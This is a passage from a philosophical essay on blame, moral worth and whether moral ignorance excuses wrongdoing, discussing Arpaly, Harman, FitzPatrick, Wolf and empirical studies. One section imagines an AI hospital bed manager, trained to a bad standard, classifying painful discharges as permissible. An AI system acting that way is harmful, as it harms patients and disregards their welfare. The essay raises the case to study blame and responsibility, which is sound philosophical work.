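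Blame varies in the opposite direction. The more concern it would have taken to do the right thing, the less indifference someone shows by failing. Being kind takes much more concern in grief than on a good day, so we excuse small unkindnesses from people who are grieving. Arpaly applies this to people who did not hide Jews from the Nazis. Perhaps morality required them to, but the concern needed was so rare that those who failed showed almost no indifference and are not especially blameworthy. So when Harman says that a wrongdoer cared too little, she can mean, on Arpaly's measure, that he cared less than it would have taken to act well in his circumstances, rather than less than a saint would have.

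Julia Driver, in a review of *Unprincipled Virtue*, thinks Arpaly should give more weight to what people actually do. Her example is people who act monstrously while tormented by their own behaviour. They respond emotionally to the right reasons, but this makes no difference to their victims. Arpaly's measure of concern partly answers this worry, since concern that never stops anyone from doing anything must be very weak. But Driver also thinks good effects matter in their own right, whereas for Arpaly they are at most evidence of what someone cares about.

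### The formula for blame

In *In Praise of Desire* (2014), Arpaly and Timothy Schroeder restate the theory in terms of intrinsic desires. They think that to desire something intrinsically is to treat it as a reward. They hold, roughly, that a person is to blame for a wrong act to the extent that it manifests ill will or moral indifference. Good will is an intrinsic desire for the complete or partial right or good, correctly conceptualized. Ill will is the corresponding desire for the wrong or bad, and moral indifference is a lack of good will.

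The words "complete or partial" cover people who care about some of what matters but not all of it. Suppose morality requires us to promote people's welfare, respect their autonomy and treat them fairly. Arpaly imagines cheering up a sad student by telling him, truthfully, that somebody liked his work. Telling him is right, but she would have said it even if it were false. She cares about his welfare but not enough about his autonomy. It would be harsh to give her no more credit than the shopkeeper, and the formula gives her some because she wants part of what is right.

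"Correctly conceptualized" means that the person must think of what she wants in the terms of the true moral theory. If utilitarianism is true, a desire for people to be happy counts as good will. A desire to do whatever is right doesn't count, and neither does a desire to obey one's father, even if he only commands things that make people happy. The definition of good will therefore includes de re concern and excludes de dicto concern.

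It also creates a difficulty, because under a true theory several features of one act may make it right or wrong. Clancy (2017) points out in *What Counts as Desiring the Actual Good?* that an act can show a good attitude towards some of these features and a bad attitude towards others, so the verdict depends on which we consider. Harman had this problem with Harry, who knew that he was pursuing a subordinate who kept refusing him, but not that this was sexual harassment. Clancy tries to settle such cases by identifying the features that count for moral worth. The resulting theory is severe, since it implies that people are often blameworthy merely for taking the wrong side on abortion or the treatment of animals, and that many who seem to mean well are morally vicious.

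### Diana and Deirdre

Many philosophers want to say that concern for people and the wish to do right can each give an act moral worth. In a recent paper, *Moral Worth: You Can't Have it Both Ways*, Arpaly argues that this is inconsistent.

Arpaly begins with two women who always act well. Diana de Dicto does so because she wants to do what is right (de dicto concern), and Deirdre de Rey because she cares about the things that make it right (de re concern). A clever teacher then convinces them both that morality requires something they have so far rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, but Deirdre still refuses and might say "if this is wrong, I don't want to be right". The test does not depend on warmth of feeling, which is one reason to hope that it could be run on a machine. Arpaly thinks that philosophers often mistake de re concern for emotion and de dicto concern for cold resolve,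 when people can feel either kind vividly or not at all, and even someone who is asleep can have both.

Before she met the teacher, Deirdre had true moral beliefs. But in what Arpaly calls a Huck Finn case, someone does the right thing for the reasons that make it right while believing it is wrong. Ted is an undramatic example. He thinks drinking is immoral, but he doesn't care much about morality as he understands it. He wants his friends to be happy. When his friend Clarissa is having a crisis, he sees that a drink would help her relax and talk, so he buys her one.

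The argument against having it both ways runs roughly as follows:

1. If a motive gives right acts moral worth, nobody is to blame for an act done purely from that motive.
2. People sometimes do wrong purely from de dicto concern, because they honestly believe that a wrong act is right.
3. So if de dicto concern gives moral worth, honestly believing an act right excuses a person from blame.
4. If believing an act right excuses a person from blame, then believing an act wrong cancels any esteem for it.
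5. So if de dicto concern gives moral worth, Huck and Ted deserve no esteem, because they believe they are doing wrong.
6. If de re concern gives moral worth, Huck and Ted do deserve esteem, because they act for the reasons that make their acts right.
7. So the two kinds of concern can't both give moral worth.

Step 1 comes from Kant's remark that a good will shines "like a jewel" even when it achieves nothing. If someone did her best from the best of motives, it is hard to see how we could condemn her. For example, if utilitarianism is true and a woman tries her hardest to make people happy but fails because she knows no economics, she isn't to blame. The principle doesn't cover people with mixed motives, or people whose mistakes come from what Arpaly calls "shenanigans": earlier culpable conduct, self-deception, or believing something irrationally because they want to.

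For step 4, Arpaly compares two mistakes about a pill. If Eve gives Sasha poison, honestly believing it to be vitamins, her belief excuses her from blame. If she gives him vitamins, believing them to be poison, she deserves no esteem for improving his health, even if she doesn't want to hurt him and simply enjoys watching him swallow purple pills. Factual ignorance thus cancels blame in the first case and esteem in the second. She says that if moral ignorance excuses at all, it must do so in the same way. Otherwise, it is unclear what we mean by calling it an excuse.

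The argument also applies to blame. A Nazi might kill Jews because he honestly believes it is his duty. If de dicto concern gives moral worth, he has an excuse. But if Huck deserves esteem despite believing his act is wrong, then by symmetry the Nazi deserves blame despite believing his act is right. So if Arpaly is right, anyone who admires Huck for his motives must agree with Harman that a sincere false belief about right and wrong is no defence. One could avoid this conclusion by not admiring Huck, and Arpaly notes that the philosopher Michael Zimmerman even considers him blameworthy. She doesn't try to refute this view here, only to show that we have to choose between admiring Huck and excusing the Nazi.

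### Can a moral mistake be honest?

Step 2 would fail if moral ignorance always came from shenanigans. Arpaly finds that explanation plausible for many of the Nazis who committed war crimes. They had gone to church and studied Kant at school, and they became Nazis as teenagers or adults, while hearing many other political views. Anger, pride or fear probably had a large influence on that change.

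But Kant believed that masturbation was a grave wrong, which doesn't follow from his theory. People have looked for an explanation in his psychology. Arpaly thinks the most likely one is that his parents, his teachers and everyone else in Europe believed it, and he never heard anyone question it. Even a genius can fail to question a belief that everyone around him shares. A moral mistake need not come from a bad motive, even if we can know moral truths just by thinking. We can know mathematical truths that way too, and students can fail calculus without wanting to get the answers wrong.

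Arpaly cites Harman's 2011 paper as a famous defence of the view that moral ignorance is never honest, but that isn't quite Harman's position. Harman blames her ruthless businessman for his belief without claiming that he cheated in arriving at it, so his mistake is honest by Arpaly's definition. They therefore seem to agree that a person can come honestly to a false moral view and still be to blame for acting on it.

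### Do moral mistakes work like factual ones?

The weakest part of the argument is the claim that moral and factual ignorance must excuse in the same way. One reason to doubt it is Harman's point that Anne's ignorance of the poison by itself explains her innocence. The case of Eve and the vitamins is similar. Eve doesn't know that the pill will do Sasha good, so she can't be giving it to him for that reason, and this fully explains why she deserves no esteem. Ted does know that the drink will help Clarissa, and he buys it for that reason. Eve's case therefore gives us no reason to think less of Ted for believing that drinking is immoral.

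Arpaly could reply that she claims only that *if* moral ignorance excuses people from blame, it also rules out praise. But someone who wants to excuse the slaveholder and still praise Huck can say that moral ignorance excuses for a reason that doesn't apply to praise. Susan Wolf, whom Tal and Tierney quote, observes that undeserved blame does a person an injustice, whereas undeserved praise is usually a harmless mistake. If we excuse the slaveholder because it would be unfair to blame him for missing what only a moral genius could have seen, we can still praise Huck, because admiring him isn't unfair to him. In a footnote, Arpaly says that asymmetries like Wolf's would not matter to her argument, but she doesn't explain why. Rosen can't use this reply, since he holds that moral and factual ignorance excuse in the same way, but others can.

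Step 3 also doesn't follow from steps 1 and 2. If a motive that gives moral worth can't lead to blameworthy acts, then people who do wrong *from a wish to do right* have an excuse. Step 3 attributes that excuse to their belief, but it might come from their motive. The mirror image of these people is someone who does right from a wish to do wrong, and Huck has no such wish.

Arpaly comes close to this reply when she considers whether de dicto concern might earn partial credit, as her benevolence towards the student did. She imagines a woman whose motives are 40 per cent benevolence, 20 per cent respect for autonomy, 20 per cent fairness, and 20 per cent a wish to do whatever she takes morality to require. If this woman believes that morality requires keeping the white race pure, that last motive can lead her to do terrible things. If she is to blame for them, her mixture of motives can't give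 full moral worth. If she isn't, Arpaly says, only her false belief could excuse her without begging the question, and if false moral beliefs excuse, Huck no longer deserves esteem. But a philosopher accused of inconsistency may use her own theory to show that it is consistent. If she thinks the wish to do right is a good motive, she can say that this motive excuses the woman. This is hard to believe about someone who acts for racial purity, but it isn't a contradiction.

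In a separate argument, Arpaly asks what a perfectly good person would do after meeting the clever teacher. Such a person can't both comply like Diana and refuse like Deirdre. Followers of Aristotle might answer that a perfectly good person would be too wise to be fooled by the teacher. Arpaly replies that wisdom takes some cleverness, and that cleverness, like strength or wealth, helps a person do good without making her a better person.

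Most of us will want the good person to refuse, but the story stipulates that the teacher is wrong and that Deirdre cares about the right things. A slaveholder who has just lost an argument with an abolitionist might also say that if this is wrong, he doesn't want to be right, and his refusal could feel much the same to him as hers does to her. But he lacks concern for the slaves, and until he has it, a wish to do right may be the only thing in him that the abolitionist can appeal to.

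### In defence of the wish to do right

Smith's charge of fetishism came out of an argument about changes of mind. When a good person becomes convinced that she ought to act differently, she usually comes to want to. Smith thought this was because moral judgments by themselves give good people new desires. His opponents had to explain it by a standing desire to do whatever is right, from which her particular desires follow. Smith objected that this makes her concern for her children or for justice derive from the desire to do right, when a good person cares about them directly. Tal and Tierney report that Brian Weatherson takes a milder lesson from Smith, that goodness as such shouldn't be a person's *only* motive.

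Hallvard Lillehammer (1997) replied with cases in which direct concern for another person is missing. In one of them, as Arpaly describes it, a woman who momentarily feels no sympathy for her husband can still spare his feelings because it is the right thing to do. Arpaly thinks this confuses caring with feeling, since the woman may care about her husband as much as ever while feeling nothing. That seems right about a passing mood, but it is less convincing if she has really stopped caring about him, since a wish to do right might then be all that keeps her from cruelty.

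Others defended the wish to do right with different arguments. Vanessa Carbonell (2013) noted that, on one prominent account, the morally best people have exactly the desire that Smith calls a fetish, and she argued that in them it is not a fetish. Ron Aboodi (2017) argued that someone with good reason to doubt her basic values needs a wish to do right, because nothing else would move her to examine them.

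Neither Arpaly nor Harman relies on Smith's charge, or needs to. Arpaly allows that de dicto concern, combined with a good deal of moral knowledge, may be a useful backup motive. Harman distinguishes Smith's complaint from her own, which is that some people's concern for morality is really concern for things that don't matter. Smith's account would also be awkward for them to use, because his good person changes what she does when her moral judgment changes, and the point of the Deirdre example is that Deirdre doesn't change what she does.

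A bolder defence holds that de dicto concern is the only motive that gives moral worth. As Tal and Tierney describe her view, Paulina Sliwa (2016) holds that a right act has moral worth if and only if the agent acts from concern to do what is right and from knowledge that the act is right. On this view, Ron's act lacks moral worth, because he can hardly know that it is right to spare Tamara when his only ground is that she is Jewish. In her 2002 paper, Arpaly was willing to grant that the wish to do right might be sufficient for moral worth when combined with knowledge, but she denied that it was necessary because of Huck's case.

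Zoë Johnson King disagrees with Arpaly about Huck. As Tal and Tierney report, she thinks that an act has moral worth only if the agent does the right thing deliberately, which Huck does not. In her view, his concern for Jim is a praiseworthy character trait, but he isn't praiseworthy for doing right, because he does it by accident. Concern for other people can easily lead someone to do wrong. In an example of Barbara Herman's, a kind passer-by helps a man struggling with a heavy painting, and the man turns out to be an art thief.

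Each side objects that the other gives credit for doing right by accident. Ron does right only because his moral beliefs happen to favor the right act in Tamara's case, and the passer-by would have done right if the man had owned the painting. But the passer-by's mistake is factual, because she didn't know about the theft. If she had cared about its victim as well as the man in front of her, knowing about it would have stopped her. Ron already knows everything relevant about Tamara. Herman's example shows that concern only for whoever happens to be nearby is unreliable. Arpaly and Schroeder can accept this by calling such concern a desire for only part of what is right.

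Tal and Tierney argue that both sides are too exclusive. They imagine three people who each reveal a friend's embarrassing secret at a party, knowing that it is wrong. Cecile does it to be the centre of attention and Sebastian does it to humiliate his friend, but neither wants to do wrong. Isabelle wants both to get attention and to do wrong. Sebastian and Isabelle both seem worse than Cecile. Sebastian's case shows that a desire to hurt someone adds to blame, as Arpaly would expect. Isabelle's case is a problem for Arpaly, because a desire to do wrong as such is not a desire for the wrong "correctly conceptualized". Tal and Tierney infer that if both kinds of motive affect blame, both can affect praise.

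Like Arpaly, they rely on a symmetry between praise and blame, but they reach the conclusion she rejects. Their judgment about Isabelle is persuasive, but the inference from her case to a claim about praise is less secure. Isabelle knows what is wrong, so she wishes to do things that really are wrong, whereas the honest Nazi's wish to do right leads him to murder because he is mistaken about what is right. If wishing to do right deserves some credit, it probably does so only in people whose moral beliefs are not too far from the truth.

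### When someone is unsure what is right

Diana and Deirdre were certain, but most people who worry about doing wrong are not, and their wish to do right often takes the form of caution. Suppose someone is 90 per cent sure that she ought to do something and that not doing it would be a minor wrong, but thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that doing it would be gravely wrong. Some philosophers say that she should hold back, for the same reason that people who don't expect a fire still insure their homes. If a minor wrong counts as 1 and a grave wrong as 100, the expected wrong is 10 (a tenth of 100) if she goes ahead and only 0.9 (nine tenths of 1) if she holds back.

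It is hard to know where such numbers would come from. Harman gives the example of pushing one person in front of a train to save five. A utilitarian thinks it is wrong not to push and a Kantian thinks it is wrong to push, but neither theory contains a scale for comparing the two errors. Harman doesn't try to solve this puzzle, because she thinks hedging rests on a mistake. If a person's degrees of moral belief determine what she ought to do, then someone certain of a false moral view ought to follow it and is not to blame for doing so. Harman thinks such people often are to blame, so she rejects the view that implies otherwise. This argument will not persuade anyone who sides with Rosen, and she admits that its premise about blame is controversial.

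Her examples do more to support her. Barbara, a police officer, has promised to practise her shooting, but she thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets. She obviously should not shoot. Harman says this is because she might kill someone, and that we don't need to add that killing would be wrong. Bernard, a slaveholder, is 90 per cent sure that he has a duty to beat his slaves, though he has heard some abolitionist speeches that trouble him. The reason he should not beat them is that he knows he would be beating captive people, and that reason would hold even if he had never heard the speeches.

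Caution and concern for people lead to the same act in those two cases, but not in the case of Bob, who has taught his son to drive and promised to teach the boy's twin sister, Sue. Bob has heard a speaker say that it is gravely wrong to teach a woman to drive. He thinks the speaker is probably mistaken, but gives him a 10 per cent chance of being right. If the speaker makes the wrong sound grave enough, Bob would have to break his promise to be cautious. Harman thinks that he should teach Sue, and that she could reasonably resent him if he refused, even if she knew that he was only trying to be on the safe side.

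But people can also be cautious about acts that have no victim. Suppose Nadia starts work in a hospice and can't see why it matters how the staff handle the bodies of patients who have died. She knows she has missed things like this before and she doesn't want to do wrong, so she asks an experienced colleague and does as he says. His advice is usually good, but one day it is bad, and she treats a body in a way she shouldn't. It seems wrong to blame her for this, and she surely deserves some credit for asking. But if respect for the dead matters in itself, Nadia doesn't care about it de re, and on Arpaly's account that looks like moral indifference.

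Arpaly's defenders might say that Nadia cares about the families and treats her colleague's advice as information about what would upset them. Harman explains a similar case this way. Betsy doesn't know what a button does, and an adviser whose moral views she rightly trusts warns her of a 10 per cent chance that pressing it is gravely wrong. On Harman's view, Betsy should hold back because the warning is evidence that the button might kill or injure someone. This explanation works for Nadia if she is missing a fact, but not if she knows everything about the families and the bodies and doubts only whether those facts matter.

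One could account for that version of Nadia by adding rightness itself to the list of things worth caring about. Arpaly would object that this is another attempt to have it both ways. It would also seem to give the honest Nazi some credit for his sincerity, unless a sincere fear of doing wrong would have kept him from staking other people's lives on a doctrine that so many rejected. Bernard has heard the abolitionists, so a man in his position who was really afraid of doing wrong would at least put down the whip. But the Hittite slaveholder never met anyone who doubted slavery, so he had no reason to be cautious, however much he wanted to do right.

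## Is it fair to blame someone who could not have known better?

The Hittite slaveholder could complain that we are blaming him for not being a moral genius. Many philosophers take this kind of complaint seriously and conclude that a wrongdoer's lack of concern can't be enough for blame. On their view, the main rival to Arpaly's, a person is to blame for a wrong only if we could reasonably have expected her to know better, because otherwise blaming her would be unfair.

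### Mr. Potter's opportunities

This view doesn't have to excuse as many people as Rosen does. He traces all blame back to clear-eyed akrasia, which is knowingly acting against one's own better judgment. FitzPatrick (2008), in *Moral Responsibility and Normative Ignorance*, agrees with Rosen that it is unfair to blame someone for acting from ignorance that wasn't his fault, but thinks ignorance can be a person's fault even if he never knowingly neglected to think.

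FitzPatrick's example is Mr. Potter, the rich businessman in Frank Capra's film *It's a Wonderful Life* (1946), who tries to close down a small savings and loan company that serves the poor families of his town. He supposes that Potter sincerely regards this as nothing worse than aggressive business. Potter's equally ruthless father brought him up to think that deeper reflection is for sissies and philosophers. Potter may never have refused to examine his values while knowing that he should.

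FitzPatrick asks what we could reasonably, and therefore fairly, have expected Potter to do about his ignorance. Potter is well educated, and for years he has lived in the same town as George Bailey, who runs the company and sees things very differently. Potter dismisses such views as "socialist" without considering them. Yet he would never take stock market advice from a single group of analysts who had a stake in the answer. He knows how one-sided sources mislead people, but he doesn't apply this to his moral beliefs. FitzPatrick blames him because he had the ability and opportunity to learn better, but didn't use them because of his arrogance, laziness and contempt.

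FitzPatrick allows several exceptions. He excuses people whose indoctrination was so extreme that they had no real chance to escape it, and people in societies where the relevant moral knowledge was out of reach. He also excuses mistakes about "hard cases", moral questions that people can get wrong even when they think as carefully as we could ask. Slavery isn't a hard case today, but he thinks it may have been one for Aristotle. He admits he has no general way to tell hard cases from those in which people ought to know better.

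### Bad luck in one's character

Harman replies that FitzPatrick makes ethics look easier than it is. FitzPatrick blames members of George W. Bush's administration for the Iraq war, among other things, and cites descriptions of the president as remarkably incurious. Harman accepts this about Bush, but points out that some of his colleagues seem to have had a well-thought-out, though extreme, agenda. She thinks most moral questions are hard cases if a hard case is any question that careful people can get wrong. FitzPatrick's exception would then excuse many of the people he wants to blame.

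This is a good reply to FitzPatrick, but it makes Harman's own view look harsher, since the harder morality is, the less fair it seems to blame people for getting it wrong. She answers that we can be to blame for failing to realise something even when no particular step would have ensured that we did. Suppose the lights go out in a building that smells of gas, and a man strikes a match to find his way. It doesn't occur to him that he might cause an explosion, but he may still be to blame. FitzPatrick could agree, because we reasonably expect adults to think of gas when they strike matches. So the example doesn't show that we may blame people for missing what we couldn't have expected them to see.

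Harman would still blame someone who could not have known better. She describes their bad luck as constitutive moral luck, which is luck in what kind of person one is, and she thinks it doesn't make them any less blameworthy.

FitzPatrick hopes to rely less on luck. He says adults in an open society keep reshaping their characters through their choices, so Potter is partly responsible for his own vices. Talbert (2013) objects in *Unwitting Wrongdoers and the Role of Moral Disagreement in Blame* that this only moves the problem to an earlier time. The young Potter didn't knowingly choose to become worse. He presumably made bad choices because early forms of the same vices made them look good.

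Talbert also draws on Neil Levy, who argues that Potter already gives other people's views as much attention as he thinks they deserve. Potter sees no reason to listen more, so he could have reformed only by doing something that seemed irrational to him. Talbert adds that if Aristotle has an excuse because his society made an easy question hard, Potter should have one too, because his vices make easy questions hard for him. Fairness alone does not seem to justify FitzPatrick in excusing Aristotle but blaming Potter.

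### JoJo and the ability to recognise right and wrong

Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, looks for a different condition on responsibility. Her best-known example is JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo accompanies his father at work, admires him and grows up to share his values. As an adult he sends people to prison, torture or death on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and when he asks himself whether he wants to be this sort of person, he answers that he does.

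Several philosophers had argued that people are responsible for acts that come from their deepest values, or from desires they want to have. JoJo passes both tests, but Wolf thinks it "dubious at best" that he is responsible. She argues that he isn't sane, in a sense she takes from the law, because he lacks the ability to know right from wrong. His upbringing alone can't be the reason, because nobody chooses theirs. Other people also couldn't help having the values they were brought up with, but those values allow them to see what matters. Wolf thinks that many Nazis, slaveholders and male chauvinists were partly insane in this sense and therefore not fully responsible.

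FitzPatrick's condition is about the opportunities a person had, while Wolf's is about whether he was able to use them. If JoJo really can't understand why anyone would object to torture, living next door to George Bailey won't help him. But it is hard for an observer to distinguish a man who can't appreciate other people's suffering as a reason from a man who never does. JoJo certainly knows that torture hurts. On Arpaly's account, he needs no other knowledge to be blameworthy, because we only have to explain why his victims' pain doesn't stop him.

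### George Bailey's protest

Talbert agrees with Levy that we can't reasonably expect Potter to discover his mistake, but still blames him. In the film, George's uncle misplaces $8,000 and Potter keeps it, hoping that the company will fail and that George will be prosecuted for fraud. George would have no grounds for resentment if someone had forced Potter to do this, or if Potter had thought he was helping. But Potter deliberately tried to ruin George for his own benefit. He thinks this was permissible only because he thinks George's welfare hardly matters, and George resents him for that attitude.

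Levy objects that Potter had no fair opportunity to act otherwise. Talbert replies that Potter's inability to avoid the act differs from a compulsion. A person with a compulsion might be unable to stop himself even if he saw good reason to, so what he does may not reflect his judgment of anyone. Potter is in full control of himself and would have returned the money if he had seen a reason to. He was bound to keep it only because he was bound to think so little of George, and this doesn't make his act any less deliberate or contemptuous.

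Bernard Williams compared blame to advice given after the event, and there is no use in advising a person to do something he has no reason of his own to do. So it may seem pointless to blame someone who can't see what he did wrong. Talbert answers that blame can also be a protest. When George insists that his welfare matters, he may have no hope of persuading Potter, but it would be strange to ask him to drop the complaint for that reason. If he dropped it, he would be conceding that he doesn't matter just because Potter can't see that he does.

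Talbert also has a good explanation of why sincerity sometimes seems to excuse people. Defenders of Robert E. Lee say that he fought for the Confederacy out of loyalty to Virginia. If he had fought only out of racial hatred, it would hardly help to add that he thought he was doing right. People are inclined to excuse him because loyalty is not a repugnant motive.

But George's protest doesn't settle whether every response we might want to make to Potter is fair. Gary Watson thought that flouting a moral demand justifies resentment only if the wrongdoer can recognise that the demand is valid. *Indifference as excuse* (2023) goes further and reverses Arpaly's measure, arguing that the more a wrongdoer acts from indifference, the less blameworthy he is "in a properly interpersonal way". This is less paradoxical than it sounds if blaming someone interpersonally means asking him for an answer,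 because someone completely indifferent to us may have none to give.

The fairness objection bears most on accountability and least on attributability, because demands and penalties raise questions of fairness that an assessment does not. If we send Potter to prison, he may fairly ask what chance he had to be different, but not if we only judge him contemptuous. Talbert means to defend resentment, which belongs to accountability. His argument is persuasive about George's resentment, but it would be much less persuasive as an argument for prison.

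### Partial excuses

Another possibility is that ignorance reduces blame without removing it. Sliwa (2020), in *Excuse without Exculpation*, argues that philosophers have wrongly treated excuses as all or nothing. A migraine is a better excuse than a slight headache for missing a friend's birthday party, and we can have an excuse and still need to ask for forgiveness. She measures blame by what she calls a wrong's *normative footprint*, which shrinks as the excuse gets better. The footprint includes the duties the wrong creates to apologise and make amends, the feelings it entitles people to have, and the ways they may change their relationship with the wrongdoer.

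Sliwa tests whether moral ignorance excuses people by comparing versions of the same case. Anna, a journalist about to report from a dangerous region, wonders whether she may deceive her family about where she is going. In the first version, a friend whose judgment she has good reason to trust tells her that she may. The friend is wrong, but Anna believes her and deceives the family. In the second, the friend correctly tells Anna that it would be wrong, and Anna believes her but does it anyway. Sliwa thinks the family may be angrier in the second version, which counts against Harman's view that doing wrong knowingly is no worse than doing it in ignorance. In a third version, somebody drugs Anna, and she has a psychotic episode in which she hears voices commanding her to deceive her family. Once the family learn this, they can't expect her to apologise. They can still expect an apology if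 she acted on bad advice, so Sliwa concludes, against Rosen, that moral ignorance doesn't remove blame entirely.

She chooses such ordinary cases because of what psychologists call the curse of knowledge. People find it hard to set aside what they know when they predict what someone less informed will do. Readers told that a slaveholder doesn't know slavery is wrong may condemn him partly because they can't quite believe he doesn't know.

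But Sliwa's own comparison has a similar weakness. When Anna ignores good advice, we naturally imagine that she is selfish or contrary, and Sliwa mentions both as possible explanations. We may then be angrier with her because she seems to care less about her family. To refute Arpaly, we would have to be sure we were imagining two Annas who care equally and differ only in what they believe.

The footprint may also measure more than blame. In Rosen's example, Goldberg investigates scrupulously and accuses Himmelfarb of embezzlement, not knowing that a colleague has framed Himmelfarb. Sliwa says Goldberg must help clear Himmelfarb's name, and she infers that Goldberg is partly to blame for what happened to Himmelfarb. By the same reasoning, Anne would be partly to blame for poisoning Bill. Most of us would rather say that Anne and Goldberg have special duties because of what they did, although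 neither is to blame. If that is right, Anna's duty to apologise after taking bad advice doesn't show that she is to blame either.

Rudy-Hiller (2019), in *Moral ignorance and the social nature of responsible agency*, reaches a middle position in a different way. He argues that noticing moral reasons is a skill people learn from their society. Before anyone had the concept of sexual harassment, people could hear a woman say no to her boss and not take it as evidence of a serious wrong. He therefore rejects Harman's claim that people who know the facts have all the evidence they need.

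He also discusses what the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Dov Cohen called a "culture of honour" in the American South. In their experiments, someone working for the researchers bumped into college students in a hallway and called them an "asshole". Southern students reacted more angrily than Northern ones, and their saliva afterwards contained more cortisol and testosterone, which are associated with stress and aggression. Suppose that a man from such a culture kills someone over an insult. His upbringing has affected what he notices and even how his body responds, so he had less than a full opportunity to see that he shouldn't. Rudy-Hiller thinks both fair opportunity and blame come in degrees. People can criticise the values they grew up with, but usually together rather than alone, so it matters whether anyone around them was already objecting.

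Arpaly could accept nearly all of this and reply that a society can teach people not to care. Rudy-Hiller's evidence helps explain how they became indifferent, but it makes them less blameworthy only if blame requires a fair opportunity to be otherwise. Even then, opportunity may not be all that matters, since two people can have the same chance to learn that an act is wrong, and only one of them may learn it. Husak (2025) argues in *Is Fair Opportunity a Comprehensive Theory of Responsibility?* that David Brink's version of the fair opportunity theory fails to account for the moral relevance of not knowing that an act is wrong.

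### How people judge JoJo and Huck

Wolf assumed that most people would intuitively agree with her about JoJo. Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, tested this on students at Bowling Green State University. Each student read one of three stories and rated JoJo's blameworthiness from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). When the story didn't mention his childhood, the average was 5.8. When it described his upbringing in a country cut off from the outside world, the average fell to 4.77, still well above what Wolf would expect. In the third story, JoJo also spends a year abroad at 21 and learns that other rulers treat their subjects with respect. Faraci and Shoemaker expected this to increase the blame, but it made no significant difference.

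In *Huck vs. JoJo*, Faraci and Shoemaker (2014) then compared blame with praise. They gave each of 336 people one of four stories about Tom, a 25-year-old white man who believes he has a moral obligation to humiliate anyone who isn't white. Tom sees a black man who has tripped and fallen. In two of the stories he spits on the man, and in the other two he goes against his beliefs, as Huck did, and helps him up. The stories also differ in how Tom became a racist. In some he grew up in New Orleans, learned to respect everyone and chose racism as an adult. In the others he grew up on an isolated island in Louisiana, where people taught him racism from childhood.

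| Tom's upbringing | Average blame for spitting (1–7) | Average praise for helping (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans, taught respect | 6.68 (84 people) | 4.28 (85 people) |
| Isolated island, taught racism | 5.40 (84 people) | 5.40 (83 people) |

The bad upbringing lowered blame by about one standard deviation, but it raised praise. Faraci and Shoemaker suggest that both effects occur because doing the right thing is harder for the Tom from the island, so people blame him less when he fails and admire him more when he succeeds. Shoemaker (Oxford University Press, 2015) says that several studies found the same pattern, in which moral ignorance reduces JoJo's blame a little but doesn't reduce Huck's praise, and sometimes increases it. In *Mental states*, a review of research on moral judgment, Kupfer et al. (2026) conclude that people consider a person's state of mind more strictly when they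 blame than when they praise. That might explain why ignorance doesn't reduce Huck's praise, but not why one Tom gets more praise than the other for the same act.

These results count against Arpaly's claim that if moral ignorance excuses people from blame, it must also cancel their praise. But the Tom study didn't vary moral ignorance. All four Toms hold the same false belief about their duty, and only their upbringing differs. The Tom from New Orleans sincerely thinks he ought to spit on the man, and people still rated his blame at 6.68 out of 7, much as Harman would expect. They may also have praised him less for helping because he had rejected the decent values he grew up with. Testing how much the belief itself matters would require another Tom who spits on the man while knowing that it is wrong.

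People's dislike of a wrongdoer may also affect how they treat his excuse. In the four studies of *Morality Influences How People Apply the Ignorance of the Law Defense* (2024), participants were lenient towards defendants who said they hadn't known the law, unless those defendants had been doing something immoral at the time. Participants sentenced the immoral defendants as if those defendants had known the law, even though all of them had broken identical laws. Participants asked about JoJo may have been just as reluctant to accept his excuse because he is a torturer.

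Wolf and Harman both appeal to what we ordinarily think, so what people ordinarily think matters to their arguments. The ratings are evidence against Wolf's claim that people see JoJo as not responsible at all, and against the idea that people think his childhood makes no difference. They can't show that people are right to blame him as much as they do. And because blameworthiness was rated on a single scale, we can't tell whether someone who circled 5 thought JoJo was cruel, deserved punishment, or both.

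### When training fixes a moral outlook

Suppose the hospital's bed manager classifies a painful discharge as permissible because its training gave it that standard. It didn't choose its training, and if it can't revise the standard, it resembles the victims of extreme indoctrination whom FitzPatrick excuses. Some philosophers would add that its designers have manipulated it. But it need not have been as isolated as JoJo was. If it is built on a language model, its training data probably included many arguments for sparing people pain. If it can explain, when asked, why such a discharge is wrong, but still classifies the next one as permissible, it would be hard to excuse it on Wolf's grounds that it can't tell right from wrong.

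The fairness objection also assumes that blame can harm the wrongdoer, as prison would harm Potter. If the bed manager has no interests, shutting it down can't be unfair to it, though there is then little point in punishing it either. If it does have interests, it has a stronger complaint than Potter, because training may have fixed its outlook more completely than any childhood could. But Altehenger and colleagues claim only that AI systems can be blameworthy in the attributability sense, and it isn't unfair to judge that an order showed disregard for a patient if it did.

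Talbert's defence of protest depends on the same condition. Talbert says that if a wild animal injured George, its behaviour wouldn't express the judgment that George's injuries don't matter, because we can't meaningfully attribute such a judgment to an animal. The patient whom the system sends home in pain can protest against it, as George protests against Potter, only if its order expresses a judgment like that about him.

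## Can someone care enough about a person and still misjudge harming them?

Harman claims that moral ignorance never excuses wrongdoing. This fits with Arpaly's account of blame only if nobody can know what an act will do to someone, care about that person as much as anyone should, and still do it because they wrongly think it permissible. Miller argues in *Can Morally Ignorant Agents Care Enough?* that people can do this. He accepts that blame depends on quality of will but argues against Harman's claim, which he calls No Excuse.

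### Believing as a way of caring

Harman thinks that believing an act is wrong because of a certain feature is a way of caring about that feature. Suppose two neighbours know that a man beats his dog. Both feel sorry for the dog, but only one thinks the beatings are wrong because they hurt it. It is natural to say that the dog's pain matters to that neighbour in a way it doesn't matter to the other, even if neither ever does anything about it.

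No Excuse seems to follow in a few steps:

1. Believing an act wrong because of some feature is a way of caring about that feature.
2. So someone who knows that her act has a wrong-making feature, but doesn't believe the act is wrong, cares too little about that feature.
3. If she acts on her belief, her act results from caring too little.
4. A wrong act that results from caring too little is blameworthy.
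5. So believing an act permissible never excuses anyone who knows the facts about it.

Step 2 doesn't follow from step 1. Visiting a sick friend is a way of caring about him, but someone who doesn't visit may care about him in other ways. Harman accepts that belief is only one way of caring about something, so she also needs her further claim that false moral views are themselves "attitudes of inadequately caring about what matters morally".

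Because of this claim, Harman thinks Huckleberry Finn deserves praise for protecting Jim but blame for believing he ought to turn him in. Her reason is that Jim's humanity moves Huck to help him but not to conclude that Jim shouldn't be a slave. Perhaps Huck cares about Jim's humanity, but not fully. Or perhaps he has two conflicting levels of care at once, much as a person can believe both that she will be off campus on Tuesday and that she will have lunch in the campus cafeteria that day.

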